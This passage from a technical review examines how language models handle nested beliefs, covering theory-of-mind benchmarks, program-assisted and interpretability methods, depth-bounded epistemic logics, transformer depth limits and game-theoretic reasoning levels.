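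A correct intermediate answer, such as what somebody believes, also doesn't prove that the model reasoned from it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a rule that things of some colours go to Anna and the rest go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's internal state always changed the colour it reported, but never changed who it said should get the object. Changing another part always changed who it said should get the object, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two effects were less separate in a second model.

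### Letting a program do part of the work

If a model improves when a program takes over one step, that step may have been its weakness. HOPTRACE, a method by You and colleagues, has the model read the story once and record, for each event, where the object is now, who learned this, and who knew that they had learned it. A program then finds the latest record that supports each part of the belief chain and returns the answer. On the certified questions about the narratives, HOPTRACE averaged 76.6% across four large models, compared with 55.2% for step-by-step prompting. It also helped when the models used extended thinking, raising fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%.

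Errors could come from encoding (working out who learned what) or from recursion (following the chain through those facts). On the 90 questions about HOPTOM's ten prototypes, replacing the models' records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%. You et al. therefore attribute the remaining errors to encoding. That is true of the combined system, but the program was certain to score 100% with correct records because it applies the same rule that defines the official answers. The result doesn't show how well a model would follow the chain by itself.

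In another, more informative experiment, the models wrote the records as before but then had to apply the program's rules themselves. The table gives percentages for all 900 questions about the narratives. The last column combines the published scores for certified questions and controls, and the two values of "about 73" follow from the published average.

| | Answers from the story | Writes records and applies the rules | Writes records, program applies the rules |
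|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | about 73 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | about 73 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 34.4 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 29.2 | 72.6 |

All four models write records of similar quality. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 can follow the chain once they have the records and the rules, so encoding accounts for nearly all of their remaining errors. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't, and they lose about 40 points when they have to apply the rules themselves. That is more than the 27 to 29 points they would gain from perfect records, so recursion looks like the bigger problem for them, at least without extended thinking.

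Even for the stronger pair, the gain has more than one possible cause. The record format requires a model to note secret watchers and people who only seemed to be paying attention, while a model answering from the story has to consider them without being prompted. When the records left out this detail and listed only who learned of each event, not who knew about whom, average accuracy fell by 23.5 points. The clearest test of recursion would be to give a model correct records, without the rules, and ask it the nested questions.

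RecToM, the method Lei and colleagues used to reach 100% on a selection of Hi-ToM questions, leaves more to the model. To answer "What does Ann think Ben thinks?", the model first decides which events Ann could observe, and then which of those Ben could observe. It then answers a plain question about where the object is, based only on the events that remain. Having the model, rather than software, also keep track of the facts lowered the Hi-ToM score by at most 1.5 points. In most of the remaining errors, the model misjudged who had observed what. For example, in a set of conversations, models treated somebody who arrived late as having heard everything.

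RecToM's results therefore point to encoding, but only because the method removes the recursion. Software goes through the names one by one, so the model handles only one change of perspective at a time. A perfect fourth-order score shows that the model can take this step reliably enough to repeat it four times. On HOPTOM, where it is harder to tell who saw what, You and colleagues' version of RecToM averaged 54.9%, no better than step-by-step prompting.

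*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) chooses an answer by checking the reasoning behind it. A small model writes up to 1,024 step-by-step solutions to a question, and a second model, the verifier, scores every step. Wu and colleagues trained the verifier on solutions to 20,000 generated stories, using a logic program to mark each step right or wrong. The method picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 36.8% to 75.0% on fourth-order questions in the style of Hi-ToM, and Qwen3-4B's from 46.0% to 65.0%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the paper reports the best result from four ways of combining the step scores.

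Choosing the most common answer, without the verifier, didn't help. The improvement therefore depends on the verifier, and the small models' errors are not just random slips, which would tend to cancel out over many attempts. A story mentions only a limited number of places, so even a model that guessed would name the right one many times in 1,024 attempts. The verifier, which has 8 billion parameters, may account for most of the ability to follow deeply nested beliefs. It also improved most scores on handwritten false-belief stories, so it had learned more than Hi-ToM's format, but those stories don't test deep nesting.

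The depth of a combined system is still the model's if the model determines what to do next, such as by writing down each person's view and working through them in order, even if this takes a thousand words. If software sets the order of the steps or picks the answer, the depth belongs to the whole system, which may still be the right thing to measure if people will use the model with that software.

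### Looking inside the model

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. An operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's activations. Researchers with access to the model's weights can alter both the activations and the attention.

You and colleagues first blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of a story, then measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole chain lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen, making it millions of times less likely for Gemma and about 180,000 times less likely for Qwen. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter chain lowered it by 0.5 nats for Gemma and 0.2 for Qwen.

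When wrong answers matched a shallower chain, the pattern reversed. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shallower chain had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, while hiding the paragraph that should have settled the question made almost no difference. You et al. conclude that these errors come from using evidence for the wrong perspective.

The experiment shows which paragraph the answer came from, but not why the model chose that answer. The paragraph that determines the correct answer is normally the one that mentions the place in it, so a model that picked "the bowl" at random would also depend on the paragraph about the bowl. The small effect of the other paragraphs doesn't explain the choice either, because a model that reasoned perfectly could show the same effect. In the ball story, even if nobody had moved the ball to the basket or the drawer, Ann would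 still think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the box.

Removing the sentence that says Carol left would be more revealing, and a tester can do this without access to the model's weights. The correct answer then changes from "the box" to "the basket", because Carol would have seen that move. A model that just names the first location would still say "the box".

Hiding paragraphs gave clearer evidence about how answer options affect the models. When the models could choose from a list, hiding the paragraph that settles the answer lowered Gemma's score by 9.0 nats and Qwen's by 4.0, compared with 16.9 and 12.5 without the list. For Qwen's fifth-order answers, the drop with the list was only about 1 nat. These smaller drops support the suspicion that options let a model work by elimination.

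Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. You et al. used pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about that name passed straight from it to the last token of the prompt, at similar layers for all three positions in the chain. It mostly didn't pass through the other names, which it might have done if the model built up Ann's view of Ben at the word "Ben" and then added Carol. A model could show this pattern if it treated the three names as an unordered list or if it combined them properly at the last token, and the researchers say they can't rule out nested representations along the way. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a general warning that patching shows what contributed to an answer in a particular set-up but doesn't fully explain the algorithm.

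In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues got further with simpler stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee". The researchers also ran the model on a second story, in which "tea" was both the answer and the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last token from this run into the first. Copying them from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", but copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is the answer to neither question.

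This happens because the middle layers hold something like "the first drink mentioned" rather than the drink's name. That means tea in one story and beer in the other. Later layers use this pointer to look back and fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They found a similar one for sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which lets the model add what Carla did to what Bob knows.

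This is good evidence that the model follows a systematic procedure, because a model that had only learned which words go together would be unlikely to output "beer". But the stories have only two characters, and the questions are first-order. Without the sentences about who can observe whom, the answer to a question about Carla's belief also depends only on what she put in the cup. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures.

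*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* looks at how models distinguish beliefs from reality. When a model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red, it stores both colours in the same way. A separate part of its activations, at the end of the question, selects the believed or the real colour. Removing the part that selects beliefs cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. Steele and colleagues found that the mechanism isn't specific to minds, since models use much the same one for the colour of a cup in a painting, in the past or in a hypothetical situation.

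Two preliminary results about nesting each come from a single model. One model used the same store of colours for a second-order question as for a first-order one. Another, with 14 billion parameters, used a different switch for the second-order question. The paper's sample second-order question has a familiar flaw, because anyone who ignores the first name still gets it right. The experiment on the switch is more credible because it used stories with three different values. Repeating it at third and fourth order, with questions that have no shortcut, would show whether a model needs a new switch for each level of nesting or can reuse one.

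## Where depth-bounded logics misdescribe language models

The assumptions about agents in depth-bounded logic are exact, so a tester can compare each one with how language models behave. Different assumptions apply depending on whether the model takes part in a situation or only reads about it.

### Readers and participants

A language model that plays a muddy child is one of the agents, so what it knows depends on what it sees and what the others say. When it reads about Ann, Ben and the keys, its task is closer to checking whether a formula is true in a possible-worlds model it has in full.

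The logic describes participants. To apply it to a reader, one has to add the reader as another agent, m. If the story settles every question, m can exclude every world except the actual one, and the truth rule for knowledge reduces to

K_m φ ↔ (φ ∧ P_m^d(φ)).

The reader knows every true statement nested no deeper than the reader's own depth, which leaves little of what makes Arthaud and Rinard's logic distinctive. It is doubtful that announcements should even use up a reader's depth, since the characters are talking to each other and not to the reader. Most tests of nesting use readers, so they test only the simplest part of the logic.

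### One depth, with no gaps below it

In the logic, an agent has a single depth in each world. Claude Opus 5.5 has a measured depth of 1 when it gives open answers and probably at least 5 when it chooses from a list of options. The other models' measured depths also change with the format or the time they have to think. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants one number per model than for the logic, which can treat each set of test conditions as a different world.

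Results under the same conditions are harder for the logic to explain. It treats all formulas of the same modal depth alike, so an agent with the necessary information should know all of them or none. Yet at fourth order, the people in the pilot by You and colleagues did far better on HOPTOM's controls than on the certified questions, even though both have the same number of layers in their wording. A depth limit that blocks the certified questions should block the controls too. People probably solved the controls by reasoning at a lower depth. If so, what matters is the depth of the easiest route to the answer, which the logic doesn't define.

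In a depth-bounded logic, an agent of depth 3 also has depth 2, so an agent that can handle third-order questions should also handle second-order ones. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on certified third-order questions (42.5%) than on second-order ones (33.0%), and so did the people in the pilot. I would not make much of either reversal. The difference for Opus is only about two standard errors, even ignoring that the questions come from ten story patterns, and it disappears when Opus reasons step by step. The people answered only three certified questions at each order, and their accuracy on the controls fell from second to third order, as expected.

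A better test would use a single story. Because knowledge implies truth, K_b K_c p → K_c p is a theorem. An agent who knows that Ben knows that Carol knows p must have depth 2 or more, which is enough to know this theorem too and conclude that Carol knows p. A model that accepts the longer statement and rejects the shorter one therefore violates the logic, and differences between stories can't be the reason. (This doesn't work with "thinks", because Ben may be wrong about Carol.)

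### Easy questions that models get wrong

In depth-bounded logics, an agent knows everything within its depth that follows from what it knows, however long the deduction. GPT-5.5's decline on plain deductions of 20 or more steps doesn't fit this, and neither do models' failures on questions that take almost no deduction.

James Zou, Mirac Suzgun and co-authors tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The question has depth 1 and the prompt contains the answer, but the model explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge the belief.

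*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) extended one of these tests to ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing an attitude. A typical prompt is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is always yes. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false than when it was true. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were more accurate when X was false (69.1%) than when it was true (54.4%).

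Nesting can't explain these differences, because all the prompts have the same structure. In one comparison that changed only the user's confidence percentage, the five largest models scored at least 73% on false claims when the user was 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points at 100%.

The errors look like a misuse of axiom T, K_a φ → φ, by which only truths can be known. If X is false, there is a good case for answering no to "Do I know that X?". The same inference is invalid for belief, but the models often seem to make it. The result for "seriously doubt" fits this explanation, since a doubt is mistaken when X is true. The result for "vaguely remember" is less clear-cut. Many philosophers think that one can only remember what is true, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

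Nguyen and Salim argue that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking. Forbidding them to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Requiring a fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. In a sample of the models' written reasoning across all 18 expressions, 42.9% was mainly fact-checking. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they reasoned this way and 75.8% of the time when they did not. The experiment with instructions is stronger evidence than the sample because it changed the behaviour directly. Almost one answer in five was still wrong under the best instruction. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

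The logic cannot represent this kind of mistake. It specifies whether an agent knows a formula, but a language model receives a sentence and must first interpret it.

Axiom T also causes trouble when the tester applies it to the model itself. By this axiom, a wrong answer can't express knowledge, so the answers a tester collects are better evidence of belief than of knowledge. Arthaud and Rinard note that removing axioms can adapt their logic to notions weaker than knowledge. Without T, the agent may have false beliefs, but it still believes everything within its depth that follows from them. An agent that believed both p and ¬p would therefore have to believe every formula within its depth, whereas a language model that contradicts itself about the location of a ball doesn't then agree to everything.

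### Text that a model can reread

In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, announcements permanently reduce an agent's depth, so an agent of depth 10 that heard the same child say "I don't know whether I am muddy" ten times would have no depth left.

A language model does not seem to use anything up in this way. The remark stays in the context, the text the model can draw on, and the model can attend to it again for every new token. A long context may cause mistakes, but these should depend on the amount of text, whereas in the logic any number of plain facts would use up nothing. Repeating one depth-1 remark ten times in a story would show the difference most clearly.

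Depth-bounded logics describe language models even less well when the models reason in writing. A model asked what Dan thinks Carol thinks Ben thinks can first write down which events Dan saw, then which of those Dan thinks Carol saw, and so on, so that each result is in the text when it starts the next step. Writing doesn't help a depth-bounded agent in this way, because the agent can't know a statement whose nesting exceeds its depth, even one it has just read.

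### What the number of layers allows

"Depth" can also mean the number of layers in a language model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models, as a series of layers that run one after another, each processing all the tokens in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can perform 96 rounds of updates before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives each round more tokens to process but adds no rounds, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out.

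This matters for tasks in which every step depends on the one before, such as tracking where five cups end up as someone keeps rearranging them. *Ceiling of a Task* trained small transformers on abstract versions of this problem. When the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought, they were always right, whatever the length of the input. Erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems.

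Theorists describe the limit with TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 without a chain of thought, and that widening it doesn't help unless the width becomes impractical. For an input of length n, a chain of about log n steps doesn't help either, although letting the number of layers grow with log n probably does. Longer chains are much more powerful. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve more problems.

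One theorem looks remarkably like a depth bound. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, studied transformers that round most of their numbers to a fixed precision. They proved that such a transformer with k layers can recognize exactly the patterns that a formula with k nested operators can define. These operators count positions in a text. For example,

#[Q_c ∧ #[Q_b ∧ #[Q_a] ≥ 1] ≥ 1] ≥ 1

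means that there is at least one c with a b before it that has an a before it. Each # counts the positions so far that meet the condition in its brackets, and the formula nests three of them.

Yang and colleagues then trained transformers to recognize strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. By their theory, a transformer with k layers can recognize strings with k + 2 blocks but not k + 3.

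| Accuracy (%) | 5 blocks | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 100 | 37 | 20 | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 layers | 100 | 98 | 100 | 75 | 29 | 12 |
| 7 layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 77 |

The limits are where the theory predicts, but accuracy declines gradually beyond them. A transformer that can't solve a task for strings of every length may still learn a rule that works for many strings. So a gradual decline on belief questions is weaker evidence against a hard limit than it seems.

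The theorem does not imply that each layer of a model provides one level of nested belief. Its operators count letters, and a belief question need not use one operator per name. Given a list of events and who knew about them, a model could check all the events against all the names in a HOPTOM question in parallel and then pick the latest match. Adding names makes each check bigger but doesn't obviously add sequential steps.

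Even when the steps do depend on each other, a model may not need a layer for each. Yang and colleagues cite a result that the number of layers needed for k successive look-ups grows only with log k. Roughly speaking, the model can combine eight look-ups into four pairs, the four pairs into two groups, and the two groups into one.

There is also a proof that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions one after another if the prompt is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states the condition as

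H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, and n the length of the prompt. Even for a single layer with 12 heads of size 64 and 16-bit numbers, the prompt would need about 10^65 tokens. The paper accordingly treats the result as a conceptual guide and not as a literal prediction.

Models may also fail long before they run out of layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found no evidence that models use their later layers to combine intermediate results in multi-step questions.

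The steep fall in HOPTOM scores from first to fourth order therefore doesn't follow from the number of layers. The architecture limits the number of dependent steps, whatever they are about. The cup problem has modal depth 0, so depth-bounded logic sets no limit on how many rearrangements an agent can follow, but a transformer that can't write out intermediate steps will fail once there are enough rearrangements.

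### Does the type of game set the level?

In 2026, Po Han Teo proposed two accounts of what limits language models in games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, which reports no new experiments, argues that models retrieve solutions to well-known games from their training but have to compute solutions to unfamiliar ones, and that the level they can reach then depends on their computing budget, context length and training data. If so, the level should rise with the computing budget and change abruptly where the context runs out.

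In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters under 360 combinations of settings. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level associated with the type of game and keeps to it from round to round, and that larger models generally retrieve higher levels.

One game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, players get 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions fell by about 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but telling it which round was the last changed its contributions at only one of the temperature settings, and Teo treats that as noise.

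This is weak evidence about levels. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, whatever the others do. A player who cares only about their own tokens should therefore give nothing at level 1 and above, so contributions don't distinguish these levels. A model that still contributes in the last round may just be generous, and Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start.

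In the other game, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get closest to two thirds of the average. The largest model chose 44.44 at every temperature. Teo counts levels from a starting guess of 50, so the model falls short of level 1, which is 33.3. But 44.44 is also exactly two steps down from 100, by way of 66.67, so the measured level depends on the assumed starting guess.

Zhang and Sarkar's results also count against the idea that the type of game fixes the level, because most of their models could play the same game at many levels when told the opponent's level. Teo's models are old and fairly small, and Teo acknowledges that stronger models did stop cooperating in the last round in another benchmark. Limits on computing seem to be a more promising explanation, but this still needs to be tested with unfamiliar games.

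### Can a variable depth save the logic?

The best defence of Arthaud and Rinard's logic is that it lets an agent's depth differ from world to world, so a model can have depth 1 when it answers immediately and depth 4 when it reasons before answering.

Without further restrictions, this defence would fit nearly any set of scores. If every question counts as a separate world, a model that passes at fifth order and fails at third can have depth 5 for the fifth-order question and depth 0 for the third-order one. The depth would then only restate which questions the model got right.

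A few results would still count against the logic. Depths can't be negative, so no choice of depth explains a wrong answer to a plain question that the story settles. Lack of depth can explain why an agent doesn't know something, but not why it confidently says something false. The test with a single story still applies if both questions are asked in one conversation.

To get further predictions, the tester has to decide in advance what counts as the same world, such as the same model, prompt, answer format and thinking budget. The tester can then estimate the depth from half of the story patterns and use it to predict the answers about the other half. If the estimate predicts them better than a smooth decline in accuracy does, the depth bound has some predictive value. HOPTOM's published scores show no clear cut-off, so they give little reason to expect this result.

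### Steps, time or awareness instead

Would a logic that limits steps, time or awareness do better?

| Finding | Depth bound | Steps or time | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking raises average fourth-order accuracy from 20.0% to 60.5% | Fits only if depth varies with thinking | Fits | Fits only if thinking brings new formulas to mind |
| Answer options raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 35.2% to 89.2% on certified questions | Fits only if depth varies with format | Fits only if options save steps | Fits |
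| Long plain deductions cause errors | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits only if the agent overlooks some of the steps |
| Models deny a belief that the user has just stated | Doesn't fit at depth 1 or above | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Awareness explains models' behavior less well than the table suggests. It predicts that mentioning the right answer should help, but GPT-6 Sol still scored about 55% on the same questions when it was given answer options. A user who writes "I believe that X" has mentioned the belief as clearly as possible, yet models still deny that the user believes X.

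A limit on steps or time fits language models best, and it agrees with the theory of transformers, in which every written token allows more computation. Time for a language model is most naturally measured in tokens written so far, so step logics and timed logics are nearly equivalent here. But both usually assume that each step is valid. A model can write a false intermediate result and build on it, so writing more doesn't guarantee a better answer.

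The models' mistakes about who saw what suggest a further limit. Arthaud and Rinard mention a logic by Philippe Balbiani and colleagues that limits steps of perception as well as steps of inference. With separate limits, a model could use up its perception steps while reading a complicated story and still have plenty of inference steps left for the question.

A tester could check whether nesting needs its own limit by writing problems that all take twelve steps but differ in how many of those steps involve a change of perspective. If only the total number of steps matters, accuracy should be the same on all the problems. If accuracy falls as the share of perspective changes rises, a general limit on steps isn't enough, and the logic needs either to give perspective changes more weight than other steps or to set a separate bound on depth.
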